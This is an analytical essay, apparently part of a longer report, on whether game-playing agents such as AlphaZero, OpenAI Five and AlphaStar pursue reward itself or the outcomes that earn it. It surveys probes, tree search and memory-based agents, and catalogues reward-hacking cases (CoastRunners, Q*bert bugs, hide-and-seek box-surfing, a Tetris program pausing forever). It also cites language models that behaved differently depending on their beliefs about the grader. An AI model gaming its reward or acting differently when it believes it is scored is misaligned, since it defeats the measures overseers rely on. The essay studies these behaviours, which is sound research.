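Suppose one chess program aims for the best result under the rules, and another aims for the most reward. With the usual chess reward, a move's expected reward is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. If move A leads to a win 50% of the time, a draw 30% and a loss 20%, its expected reward is 0.30. If move B leads to a win 40% of the time, a draw 55% and a loss 5%, its expected reward is 0.35, so the reward-seeker plays B. The other program also plays B, as long as it values a draw halfway between a win and a loss.

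Play can reveal some things about a program's goals. A program that cared only about wins, and thought a draw as bad as a loss, would choose A. But no position can show whether a program wants the result or the reward, because the reward is just the result written as a number. Carlsmith concedes that the line between the reward process and the thing it rewards "can get blurry fast", and in chess there is almost no line, since the rules that define a win also determine the reward. A program that wanted to win and one that wanted reward would play differently only if the scoring went wrong. If a bug recorded a win for the player who had been checkmated, a reward-seeker that knew about the bug would try to get checkmated.

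This is the identification problem, and Bayes' rule shows roughly how large it is. Suppose we initially think an agent is equally likely to be a win-seeker or a reward-seeker. A win-seeker would certainly produce a normal-looking record, and a reward-seeker would produce one with 99% probability, since it has a 1% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the scoring. If we then observe a normal record, the odds of a reward-seeker go from 1 : 1 to 0.99 : 1, and its probability falls from 50% to 49.7%. If the initial probability were 20%, it would fall to 19.8%. Even if we count the three agents as independent cases and assume they were either all reward-seekers or all win-seekers, the probability that all were reward-seekers falls only from 50% to 49.2%.

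Counting each game separately gives far more than three observations, but they are not independent. OpenAI Five alone played 7,257 games against the public. If a reward-seeker had an independent 1% chance of revealing itself in each game, the probability of it never doing so would be about 2 in 10³², low enough to settle the matter. However, whether the scoring has a flaw and whether the agent can find it are facts about the setup that stay the same from game to game, so an agent with no opportunity in one game has none in the others.

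An observation would be more useful if a reward-seeker rarely looked normal in it. If a reward-seeker looked normal only 10% of the time, seeing normal behavior would lower the probability of reward-seeking from 50% to 9%. Højmark and colleagues created such conditions for language models by changing what the models believed about their grader. A late snapshot of o3 broke a promise 87% of the time under one belief and 9% under the opposite one.

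The game-playing agents therefore give little reason to change one's view of premise 4. Carlsmith finds it natural to expect goals somewhere near reward, especially in models that understand their training, while Turner does not. AlphaZero's skill at chess is consistent with both views. The record does support the more modest claim that very hard training under these conditions produced no tampering anyone noticed. That is enough for a developer who plans to keep the conditions as they are, but it doesn't show what the agents would do if the conditions changed.

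### Looking inside the network

Even if two motives produce the same moves, the difference might be visible in the computation behind those moves. Researchers know more about how chess networks work internally than they do about most other game-playing agents.

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess again, for a million updates, and examined what its network learned during training. They began with a list of human chess concepts, each defined as a function that turns a position into a number. For example, one function gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Some concepts, such as material balance, piece mobility and king safety, came from Stockfish's evaluation code. Another 116 were their own, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

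For each concept, they ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each of its 20 layers produced. They then trained a probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the value of the concept. The training penalized large weights so the probe would rely on only a few of the numbers. If a probe does well on positions that were not used to train it, the layer contains the information in an accessible form. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training to chart which concepts the network represented, when it acquired them and in which layer.

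A probe might do well even if the network had learned nothing, so the researchers included two controls. In one, they trained the probe on the raw board instead of a layer of the network, and in the other they trained it to predict random numbers. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's layers than from the raw board, so the network was computing something relevant to them. Many also appeared at about the same early point in training, when the network's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run developed in much the same way.

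McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's value output, v, from the concepts. Early in training, material was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only much later. A human learner might well progress in the same order. The concepts never fully predicted v, and they stress that probes measure correlation. A probe can show that a network contains information about king safety without showing that the network uses it to choose a move.

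A more basic limit for studying reward-seeking is that a probe of this kind can only detect representations of things that differ between positions. "A program will score this game and use the score to update me" is equally true of every position, so the probe could not detect whether the network represented it. The only quantity related to reward that varies is the expected result.

The network's output v predicts the game's result, which is also the reward. An agent that wants to win needs to estimate its chance of winning, and an agent that wants reward needs to estimate how much it will get. In AlphaZero both estimates would be the same number, computed in the same way from the same features of the board. Since v is trained to predict a result that is also the reward, one could equally say that AlphaZero represents its reward or that it represents who is winning. Distinguishing the two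 would require positions in which result and reward differ, and training included none.

McGrath and colleagues' training run was a slight exception to premise 3, though probably a harmless one, because v could affect the results of games. In 80% of the practice games, a player resigned and lost as soon as v predicted an expected score of 5% or less for it, so a network that never predicted defeat would never have resigned. But training moves v towards the results and does not reward it for being high. The program also played the remaining 20% of games to the end, so a falsely optimistic v would still have been trained on many real losses.

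*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero's network without naming them in advance, checked that another AI could learn them and that they were rare in human play, and gave puzzles based on them to four of the world's top grandmasters. The paper remarks that humans and AlphaZero have different motivations in chess, since AlphaZero learns to evaluate a position accurately on the assumption of perfect play. That remark describes what the network is trained to do, and the concepts are about chess positions, so neither shows whether the network's goal is to win or to get the point awarded for winning.

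A second line of research looks for planning. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that works much as AlphaZero does. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied its network without the program's search to learn whether the network considers future moves or only recognizes promising patterns in the current position, such as the shape of a knight fork. They chose tactical puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find without thinking ahead.

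Jenner and colleagues used methods that test causes, which probes do not. In activation patching, a researcher replaces part of the network's internal activity with activity from a different position and measures how the output changes. They found that patching the activity on squares where later moves of the best line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Setting to zero a single connection that carries information between two squares also had an outsized effect on the odds of the correct move. So in at least some positions, the network uses information about moves it has not yet played.

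Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and analyze more than one line of play, though the extent of both depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" and concluded that the look-ahead still works on them, but other learned preferences override it.

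These results bear on the rows of Byrnes's table because they make it more plausible that a network such as OpenAI Five's planned without a search. But Leela's network looks ahead to moves on a board, and this doesn't settle how it treats its reward. The overruled look-ahead also shows that a network can contain a working mechanism that does not determine its behavior. Anyone inspecting a network for reward-seeking would therefore have to find a representation of reward and also show that it determines what the network does.

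Researchers can test whether a model's behaviour depends on a representation of reward or of its grader if they can find that representation. Højmark and colleagues mention that Anthropic identified a representation of the grader in its language model Claude Fable 5, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. A similar experiment on AlphaZero would need a representation of reward that is separate from the state of the game, and nobody has found one.

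### Direct tests

No one appears to have tested AlphaZero, OpenAI Five or AlphaStar directly for reward-seeking, partly because the existing tests are for systems that can understand an offer. Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully give an AI full control over its own weights and training inside a sealed-off computer and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. Developers can't make this offer to a network whose only input is chess positions.

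One could instead add a new move to the game, a button that ends it and gives a reward of +1. A network that has finished training has never encountered the button, so any probability it gave to pressing it would be accidental. If training continues with the button in place, then once the agent presses it and gets the reward, the update makes pressing it more likely, as it did for the centre square in noughts and crosses. Before long the agent presses it every game. This would show what training does with an exposed reward channel, but not what the agent was seeking before the button existed.

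Another approach is to change what earns the reward and see whether the agent follows. A reply in the forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes how this would work in a very simple game, where an agent chooses between two levers and only the left one gives reward. A network without any input learns to pull the left lever. If training then stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one forever. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input, and has trained through many such swaps, would switch after perhaps five unrewarded pulls, even though its weights stay fixed. The reply argues that this second network is optimizing for reward, even though the method that trained it only reinforces actions.

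AlphaZero resembles the first network. If someone stopped its training and changed the scoring so that losing earned +1, it would keep delivering checkmate because it could not detect the change. A reward-seeker that could not detect the change would do the same, so this behavior would not show that AlphaZero never sought reward. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had memory, but only of the current game. A fair test would require an agent that can observe its rewards and is trained in games where the rewarded outcome varies, but that would be a different agent, trained to follow reward.

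The closest thing to a fair test involved a much smaller game player, which Højmark and colleagues cite as an example of right behaviour for the wrong reason. Its training rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right, even though the coin was in plain view and within reach. That counts against reward-seeking in this one agent, and it fits Turner's view that training can reinforce anything that accompanies reward, such as running right. AlphaZero, too, may be neither of the two programs imagined above. It may pursue something else that has accompanied winning in every position it has met.

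## Whether AlphaZero's tree search already pursues reward

Some critics think premise 4 is false for AlphaZero, regardless of what its network has learned. AlphaZero picks each move by searching for the best expected result, and the result is the reward, so on this view it is built to optimize reward. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, raised this objection with Turner, and they argued about it in forum comments. Their disagreement depends on where the numbers in the search come from.

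### How the search chooses a move

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the formulas for the search in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program. AlphaZero uses almost the same search. The program builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board. For each move a in a position s, it stores the number of simulations that have gone through the move, N(s,a), the average value they returned, Q(s,a), and the probability the network assigned to the move before any search, P(s,a).

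1. **Select.** From the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q(s,a) + u(s,a), until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. **Expand.** It adds that position to the tree, with a visit count of zero for each of its legal moves.
3. **Evaluate.** The network looks at the new position once and returns its move probabilities and v, its prediction of the result. If the game is over in that position, the rules supply the true result instead.
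4. **Back up.** The program passes the value back along the path it took. Every move on the path gets one more visit, and its Q becomes the average of all the values that have come back through it.

The term u is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has seldom tried:

u(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to all moves in s) / (1 + N(s,a))

The constant c sets how adventurous the search is. As a move collects visits its bonus shrinks, so Q counts for more and more. When the simulations run out, the program plays the most visited move. (In training it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, to get more varied games.)

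Suppose a Go program is choosing between two moves. The first wins narrowly with probability 0.95, so its value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The second wins by a wide margin, but only with probability 0.85, so its value is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. Suppose also that the network initially gives the second move the higher prior probability, that c is 1, and that every evaluation of a move equals that move's average value.

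| | Narrow win | Wide win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value Q | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Network's initial probability P | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Visits after 10 simulations | 5 | 5 |
| Q + u at that point | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Visits after 800 simulations | about 710 | about 90 |

The eleventh simulation still goes to the wide win, because the network's preference gives it a larger bonus. By the end of the search, the narrow win has almost eight times as many visits, so the program plays it.

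### Winning, and winning by more

The table doesn't record the size of a win. Go players noticed the effect early, as AlphaGo and its successors gave away points when they were ahead and often won by very little. *SAI* (2019) describes a Go program, SAI, that can aim for a high score instead of only a win. Two strong amateurs reviewed 40 won games without knowing which program had played them. Half were by Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, and half by SAI playing for a high score. The amateurs found no suboptimal moves in 18 of SAI's 20 games and 11 of Leela Zero's 20. But Leela Zero had won all 200 games of its match, while SAI had won 194 of 200.

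*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) attributes the careless moves to the reward, which is the same whether the program wins by half a point or by fifty. Similarly, AlphaZero had no explicit incentive to finish a won chess game quickly.

If the reward were the final margin, the search would choose differently. Suppose the first move has a 95% chance of winning by half a point, the second has an 85% chance of winning by 20, and a loss is by 10 points either way. The first move is then worth 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 10, or about zero, and the second is worth 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 10 = 15.5. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) predicted that trading win probability for margin in this way would make a program weaker.

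In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a version of Leela Zero to predict the score difference on a small 9 × 9 board, over 1.4 million games of self-play. It then lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, several of them from clearly better positions. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried to enlarge its margin when a narrow win was available, and lost as a result. The experiment isn't a perfectly clean test, because Pasqualini and colleagues still promoted new networks according to games won, and training stalled early for reasons that may have little to do with pursuing a larger margin.

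So the way these programs play depends on what earns reward. The program trained on points gave up wins to get more points, whereas a program with a win/loss reward gives up points to make a win safer. This rules out the guess that AlphaZero wants as much territory as possible. It doesn't show whether AlphaZero wants to win or wants the +1 it gets for winning, because a program with either goal would choose the narrow win in the table.

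### Branwen's case

Branwen's argument starts from what the search would do with unlimited time. Each simulation adds a position to the tree, until it contains every possible continuation of the game. Every branch then ends in a finished game, which the rules score correctly. These true results swamp the network's guesses, and the search picks the move with the best achievable reward. It would lose the game or give up pieces if doing so earned more reward.

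On this account, AlphaZero's network is a cache. Programmers often store the answers to a slow calculation so that the program need not repeat it, and storing them doesn't change what the program calculates. AlphaZero's network stores answers to a search too large for any computer to finish. Some of these answers are wrong, but Branwen finds it baffling to conclude from this that the system isn't optimizing reward. As the program searches longer and trains more, the errors shrink and the answers move closer to the true reward.

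Branwen also pointed to the narrow margins by which such programs win. They sacrifice territory to secure a win when ahead and take large risks when behind. A program that had merely learned to favor capturing stones or holding territory would not do that.

Search makes AlphaGo Zero much stronger. Its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network played its highest-probability move without search. The lower rating is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. Search therefore added 2,130 points, on a scale where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75% of games.

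### Turner's reply

Turner answered that a system can learn an evaluator from reward, and search with it, without the whole system optimizing for reward. The system might optimize for something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces, or "something stranger". Turner would have agreed with Branwen if most of the optimization came from searching over the reward signal directly, but thinks most of it comes from the learned evaluator.

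Turner is right about where the search's numbers come from for most of a game. The original AlphaGo played many of its simulated games to the end with a fast, crude policy, which put some real results into every search. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero dropped this, so their searches contain a real result only when a simulation reaches the end of the game.

In its chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero had a minute per move and examined about 80,000 positions a second, or about 4.8 million per move. A typical chess position has around 30 legal moves, so a tree containing every continuation would exceed that number by the fifth half-move. AlphaZero searches selectively and goes much deeper along promising lines, but in the opening, nearly every value in its tree is a prediction by the network. The complete tree of a game with 40 moves by each side would have around 10¹¹⁸ branches. Branwen's unlimited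 search is a mathematical limit that the real program doesn't approach until the last moves of a game.

Search produced the 2,130-point rating gap, but mostly by combining the network's own predictions. Turner's condition was about search over the reward itself, so the gap doesn't settle the question in Branwen's favor.

AlphaGo Zero's training record offers some evidence on how well the predictions track the true result. Silver and colleagues report that after three hours of training, the program concentrated greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours its play showed a grasp of the basics of influence and territory, and by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles at once. So for a while AlphaGo Zero pursued one of the correlates that Turner mentions, or at least played as if it did. Further training removed this tendency, as Branwen would predict,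 because a player who grabs stones loses games and the evaluator learns from the losses.

A correlate that never causes the system to lose a game in training would not go away like this. The best-documented example is KataGo's errors with large rings of stones, described in the section on training, which even very long searches did not reliably correct.

An argument in the AlphaZero paper may explain why. The paper argues that averaging over many positions makes the network's errors cancel out, whereas traditional chess search carries the largest error up to the top of the tree. But averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. If the network misjudges every position with a ring in the same way, the average will be just as wrong until the search goes far enough to reach the capture.

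Branwen could fairly call this a wrong entry in the cache. KataGo doesn't seem to be pursuing the capture of its own stones, and it would presumably avoid the ring if its search found the capture. The example shows that an evaluator's estimates can differ from the true result for a long time under heavy search, but it is weaker evidence that the evaluator has a goal of its own.

*Reward is not the optimization target* at first said that the choice of algorithm might matter but that its main lessons probably held in general. In September 2023, Turner narrowed this claim by adding a note that the post addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting". Model-free methods, such as PPO, learn without a simulator of their environment. AlphaZero is outside this setting because it has a perfect simulator of chess. Turner still doesn't expect a search guided by a learned evaluator to optimize reward,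 and suggests that the key factor is probably how much of the computation comes from search during play.

### A thought experiment: changing the rule after training

One could separate the search from the evaluator by changing the scoring rule after training. This is a thought experiment, but something close to it occurs in Go. White gets bonus points, called komi, for moving second. AlphaGo Zero trained with a komi of 7.5 points, which its network can't observe. Professionals also play with a komi of 6.5, and *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* says that programs trained this way can't be used for those games.

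Suppose a programmer changes the komi to 6.5 in the code that scores finished games inside the search, but does not change the network. Late in the game, Black can choose between two moves. The safe move leaves Black 7 points ahead on the board. The risky move leaves Black 9 points ahead with probability 0.4 and 5 points ahead otherwise.

| | Safe move | Risky move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value under the old komi (7.5) | −1 | −0.2 |
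| Value under the new komi (6.5) | +1 | −0.2 |

The safe move used to lose by half a point and now wins by half a point. Let f be the share of simulations through it that reach the end of the game. Those return +1 under the new rule, while the others return the network's outdated −1, so the safe move's Q is f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1. When f is more than 0.4, Q exceeds −0.2 and the program follows the new rule. Below that, it still follows the rule it trained on. In practice the program would need a longer search than this suggests, because the network's initial probabilities also come from the old rule and steer simulations away from the safe move.

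AlphaZero would play by the old rule in the opening, where f is nearly zero, and by the new one in the last few moves. As the search grows without limit, f approaches 1 everywhere, which is Branwen's case again.

AlphaZero would behave more oddly if the search's scoring code gave −1 for delivering checkmate in chess. It would still steer towards positions that its network evaluates as won, but when it could mate in one move, the search would find the −1 and choose a different move.

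In both examples the programmer edits the scoring code inside the search. In the previous section, reversing the reward changed only the number sent to the training procedure, so it is still correct that AlphaZero would go on giving checkmate. One function could both predict how a simulated game would be scored and supply the number used to train the network, but these are different jobs. If the programmers made the two scores differ, the search would follow its own copy and ignore the number that updates the network. A system pursuing that number would ignore the search's copy instead, if it could find out about the change. Even with unlimited search, then, AlphaZero maximizes a stored rule for scoring boards, which matches the reward only as long as the programmers keep the two the same.

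Some later programs separate predicting the outcome from valuing it. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* describes a network that predicts how a game will end, plus a ranking of the possible endings from best to worst. A new ranking could take effect at every position in the tree, including those where the game isn't over, so the program could follow the new rule from the first move. KataGo partly fits this design. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that its network predicts the final score and the owner of each point on the board as well as the winner. Wu also varied the komi and other rules at random during training, so a single network can handle all the variants. A program's response to a new scoring rule thus depends heavily on whether the rule varied in training.

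### Agents with memory

Branwen's second argument also rests on this point, and it applies to the setting where Turner's thesis is supposed to hold. A method that only reinforces actions may still produce a network that itself tracks reward. Branwen's example is the recurrent network from the previous section, which sees its past rewards and switches levers with its weights frozen.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) built a small recurrent network of this kind. They used an ordinary model-free method to train it for 20,000 episodes on two-armed bandits, which are slot machines with two levers. At the start of each episode, they randomly drew a new payout probability for each lever. The network then pulled levers 100 times, receiving its last action and last reward as inputs at every step.

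The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network 300 new episodes. It still learned within each episode which lever gave more reward. On average it lost less reward to bad choices than two standard algorithms written for such problems, though it did not match the best possible strategy. When they trained a network without the reward input, it performed at chance.

A second experiment is closer to Branwen's switching levers. The payout probabilities changed during the episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The network was able to infer the speed of change from its rewards alone, and it gave recent rewards more weight when the change was fast.

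The third experiment had eleven levers. One gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave at most 1, but its exact reward revealed which lever gave 5. The network had five pulls. It learned to give up some immediate reward by using the first pull on the informative lever, then use the other four on the lever that gave 5. This earns about 20.5 on average, while trying the other levers one by one until finding the 5 would earn about 11.

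In another test, the network had to choose between two pictures it had never seen during training, one of which gave a reward. After a single trial, it always chose the rewarded picture. It had learned to pick whatever had just been rewarded, a rule it could not have learned from any particular picture.

These results show that model-free training can produce more than habits. The networks come close to being reward-seekers by Turner's definition, since such a network would very likely pull a useless lever if someone fed it false reward readings for doing so. They don't quite fit every sense of the term from the previous section, because a bandit has no task apart from its payouts and the network needs no concept of a grader.

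### Could OpenAI Five or AlphaStar have learned this?

Both agents had recurrent networks and trained by model-free methods, so Branwen's second argument could in principle apply to them. But the bandit networks also received their rewards as input, and what earned reward changed from one episode to the next. Both conditions were mostly absent for these agents.

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar observed only the current game, and the reward for winning came when that game ended, too late for them to use any memory of it. OpenAI Five could have reconstructed much of its shaped reward during a game, because a Dota 2 player can see its own gold, experience and deaths. But a unit of gold had the same basic reward in every game, apart from the reduction for game time and the slow changes that the developers made during the project. An agent gains nothing by working out during a game what is rewarded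 if the answer is always the same, because training can build the answer into the weights, as it did for the lever-puller without memory.

AlphaStar is a more interesting case because its reward varied. It sometimes received extra reward for following a summary of a human player's strategy, which the network could see. Branwen remarks that a recurrent network would quickly learn to use an input that shows which lever gives reward, and the summary worked somewhat like such an input. AlphaStar could learn that following summaries tends to be rewarded, but it couldn't check during a game whether following the current one was.

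So the set-ups make it unlikely that either agent learned to track reward as the bandit networks did. This is an inference from what the agents could observe, and nobody has looked for such a mechanism inside them. Their memory was probably more useful for tracking the opponent, who did change from game to game.

### How much of the dispute is verbal

Much of the disagreement over whether AlphaZero optimizes reward is about words. Turner told Branwen that they might be using the phrase "reward as optimization target" differently. They could agree on every line of AlphaZero's code and still disagree about whether it optimizes reward. If the phrase means choosing actions by their estimated reward, AlphaZero does so, since that is what Q measures. If it means caring about the reward signal rather than the things that have earned it, the formula for Q doesn't settle the question, because in chess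 the two have always been the same number. Another participant described systems like AlphaGo as searching for actions that maximize a learned objective, which both sides could probably accept.

Even if Branwen and Turner agreed on a definition, they would still disagree on two points. Branwen expects the evaluator's errors to fade with more search and training, while Turner thinks the evaluator could settle on something other than winning. The beginner's habit of grabbing stones and the ring that KataGo failed to detect give each of them some support. The two writers also disagree on whether the unlimited search or the program that actually ran is the better guide to future systems. That depends on how much those systems will search and what their evaluators learn, so evidence from chess can't settle it.

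The choice of definition matters less for premise 4 than it seems. Under Branwen's usage, AlphaZero was a reward maximizer all along, but its simulator contained only legal moves, so searching longer could find better chess but never a way to edit the score. The simulator enforces premise 3 inside the agent's own planning. If a planner's model of the world included its reward channel, the same formula, Q + u, would rank tampering with that channel alongside every other plan.

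## Games in which the reward missed the task or the scoring could be reached

The developers' papers are detailed enough to check premise 3, that the three agents could affect their reward only by playing. But the papers can't show whether the premise matters, because agents like these might not have tampered with a scoring system even if they could reach it. Other game-playing programs, most of them much smaller, provide some evidence, because they had a flawed reward or machinery they could disturb.

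### What the three agents could observe and do

Silver and colleagues encoded each chess move as a starting square and one of 73 ways to leave it: 56 moves along a line or diagonal, eight knight moves, and nine ways to promote a pawn to something other than a queen. With 64 starting squares, the chess network had 4,672 outputs. The Go network had 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and the shogi network had 11,259. A player could influence the result used in training only through the position on the board and the length of the game.

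OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values at every time step. Most described up to 189 units, such as characters and buildings, including their positions, recent health and attack strength. Others gave the time, the terrain and the team's gold. The reward was not among the inputs. The network then chose an action, such as attacking or casting a spell, and a target, a spot near the target and the exact frame on which to act. If the target was invalid, nothing happened. Hand-written scripts bought items and decided which abilities to improve, so the network controlled less than a human player does.

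Berner and colleagues ran the game and the network on separate machines. A small server program attached to the game passed observations out and the network's commands in, and the network sent the game nothing else. OpenAI's own reward function turned game events into numbers.

Vinyals and colleagues placed a monitoring layer between AlphaStar and StarCraft II that let through at most 22 non-duplicate actions every five seconds. AlphaStar chose what to do, with which units, where, and when to next observe the game. It was shown a summary of a human strategy, which was part of what its extra reward was calculated from, but it could raise that reward only by building what the summary listed.

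So no legal action changed how any of the three agents was scored. But Premise 3 is more secure for AlphaZero than for the other two. The rules of chess are short, and one can list every move. Dota 2's rules take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and nobody can rule out that some odd sequence of ordinary commands triggers a bug that increases the agent's reward.

AlphaStar's interface gave it small advantages over people, such as selecting any set of units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit them, and they credit its training on human play. Its good behaviour therefore came partly from learning from human play, as well as from the limits on its interface.

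### When does a reward match the task?

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, give a definition that helps to sort the other cases. They compare two functions, each of which assigns a value to everything that might happen over an agent's lifetime. One expresses what the designers want and the other what the agent is set up to maximize. After putting both on the same scale, they define misalignment as

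E[ |designers' value − agent's value| ]

where the average E is over the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. A reward can therefore match the task for one policy and miss it for another. Suppose the two values agree whenever a boat races normally and differ by 2 when it goes round in circles. For a beginner that circles in one race out of a thousand, the misalignment is 0.002. For a trained agent that always circles, it is 2, although nobody has changed the reward.

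Everitt and Hutter also point out that standard models of reinforcement learning treat the agent as separate from its environment, which it rarely is in the real world. They add a way for the agent's actions to alter the agent itself. A chess program's moves can't alter the program, except through ordinary training on the games it plays.

The table sorts the cases by whether the reward matched the task and whether the agent could reach the machinery that ran or scored the game. In the right-hand column, "matches" means the reward would have matched the task if the agent had left the machinery alone.

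| | Machinery out of reach | Machinery within reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward matches the task | AlphaZero; roughly, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar | Tic-tac-toe; tomato gridworld; language models told to beat a chess engine |
| Reward misses the task | CoastRunners; StarCraft II's in-game score; Q*bert; hide-and-seek | Tetris |

### Rewards that missed the task

CoastRunners, the boat-racing game mentioned earlier, gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company tested an agent on the game, assuming that the score would reflect how well it raced. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average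 20% more than human players.

The boat hit targets, which the game rewarded with points, and never interfered with the counter that added up those points. An agent that had learned only to pursue targets would have done the same, so the boat's behavior is reward hacking but not evidence of reward-seeking.

OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly all humans would try to finish the race. AlphaStar's training used a similar approach, which is another reason to be careful about crediting its behaviour to the win reward alone.

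Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) introduced StarCraft II, the game AlphaStar played, as a research environment with two possible rewards. One was the result of the match, which they called "the real reward that we care about". The other was the change in a running score devised by Blizzard, the game's publisher. That score adds up a player's resources, upgrades, and units and buildings, including those still under construction. It rises as the player mines and falls when the player loses units, so it is only loosely related to winning.

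*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that an agent trained on this score against one of the game's easier built-in opponents could miss its best chance to win, because it ignored openings to attack the enemy base while trying to improve its score. OpenAI Five's shaped reward might have caused the same kind of delay.

The mismatch was worst against weak opponents, which makes sense because a strong opponent punishes a player who collects resources instead of attacking. In CoastRunners, no opponent could punish the agent for circling. OpenAI Five played against copies of itself, so a team that put off winning risked losing the game, which probably kept its shaped reward closer to the task than the list of rewarded events suggests.

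Against a harder built-in opponent, the agent in the same paper learned relatively poorly from the faithful reward, which counted only wins and losses, and did better with a handcrafted one. Designers therefore have a practical reason to accept a reward that only approximates the task, especially if they have less computing power than DeepMind.

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and tries to complete each level while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents to play it with an evolution strategy, a method that needs no information about which actions earned the points:

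1. The program makes 798 copies of a neural network with 1.7 million adjustable numbers and adds different random noise to each copy.
2. Each copy plays one game.
3. The program ranks the copies by score and takes a weighted average of the best 50.
4. The average becomes the starting point for the next round.

The best copy gets about 8% of the weight and the fiftieth gets almost none. The weights depend only on rank, so a top score of a million has no more influence than a top score of twenty thousand.

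One agent stopped advancing through the level. Instead, it repeatedly waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. Each time, the agent lost a life but earned enough points for the kill to gain a new one. Another agent found a bug. After finishing the first level, it hopped about apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain, the game did not move on to the second level, the platforms started to blink, and the agent quickly collected close to a million points.

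The bug worked in only 8 of that agent's 30 evaluation games. Eight scores near a million would give an average of about 260,000, and the best of the three main Q*bert runs averaged 263,242. Two hours into training, no run had averaged more than 8,000. The low success rate suggests that the network had learned a sequence of hops that often set off the bug, rather than a general way to get points from it. As in CoastRunners, this is reward hacking, and it doesn't require the network to represent its reward.

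It did not take much computing power either. Each run used 400 processors for ten hours, or 4,000 processor-hours. OpenAI Five used at least 80,000 processors for 180 days just to play its games. That is more than 340 million processor-hours, over 80,000 times as many.

### Hide-and-seek

In the case most similar to OpenAI Five, the agents took much longer to find an exploit than in the other cases. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained with the same learning method, PPO, and the same large-scale training system as OpenAI Five. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The agents got no reward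 for using objects.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb in after another 75 million games, and after 10 million more the hiders learned to drag the ramps away and lock them in place. Baker and colleagues thought no new strategies would follow.

But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The simulation let agents move themselves even when they were not standing on the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it moved the box too. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built a shelter. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders run out of the play area behind boxes, and agents exploit errors in the simulated physics.

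The reward was calculated correctly throughout, since a seeker riding a box really could see the hiders. The fault was in the simulated world, which allowed actions its designers had not intended. Riding a box still counts as reward hacking, but it is very different from reward-seeking, because the seekers could have learned everything they did from the positions, speeds and distances they observed.

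At 240 time steps a game, 380 million games come to about 91 billion steps. That is about half the play used to update each AlphaStar agent and over 30 times the positions used in AlphaZero's chess training. The Q*bert exploit took only hours to find on a modest cluster, but this one appeared long after the designers thought the agents had run out of new strategies. Finding no exploits is therefore weaker evidence that none exist in a complicated game than in a simple one. Dota 2 and StarCraft II may contain bugs that their agents never reached.

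### Machinery within reach

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a system that plays games for Nintendo's 1980s console without learning a policy. One program infers what "winning" is from a human's play, and a second program searches for the button presses that win the most.

The first program looks for values in the console's memory that tend to go up as the human plays, and ranks them by importance. It compares two moments in a game the way a dictionary orders words. If the most important value is the level number and the next is the distance travelled, any position in level 2 ranks above every position in level 1, and distance only breaks ties. The second program tries out sequences of button presses in an emulator, a software copy of the console. Both programs ran on a single computer.

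In Tetris, falling pieces pile up until the player runs out of room. When Murphy's program was about to lose, it paused the game and never resumed it, because every other button led to defeat.

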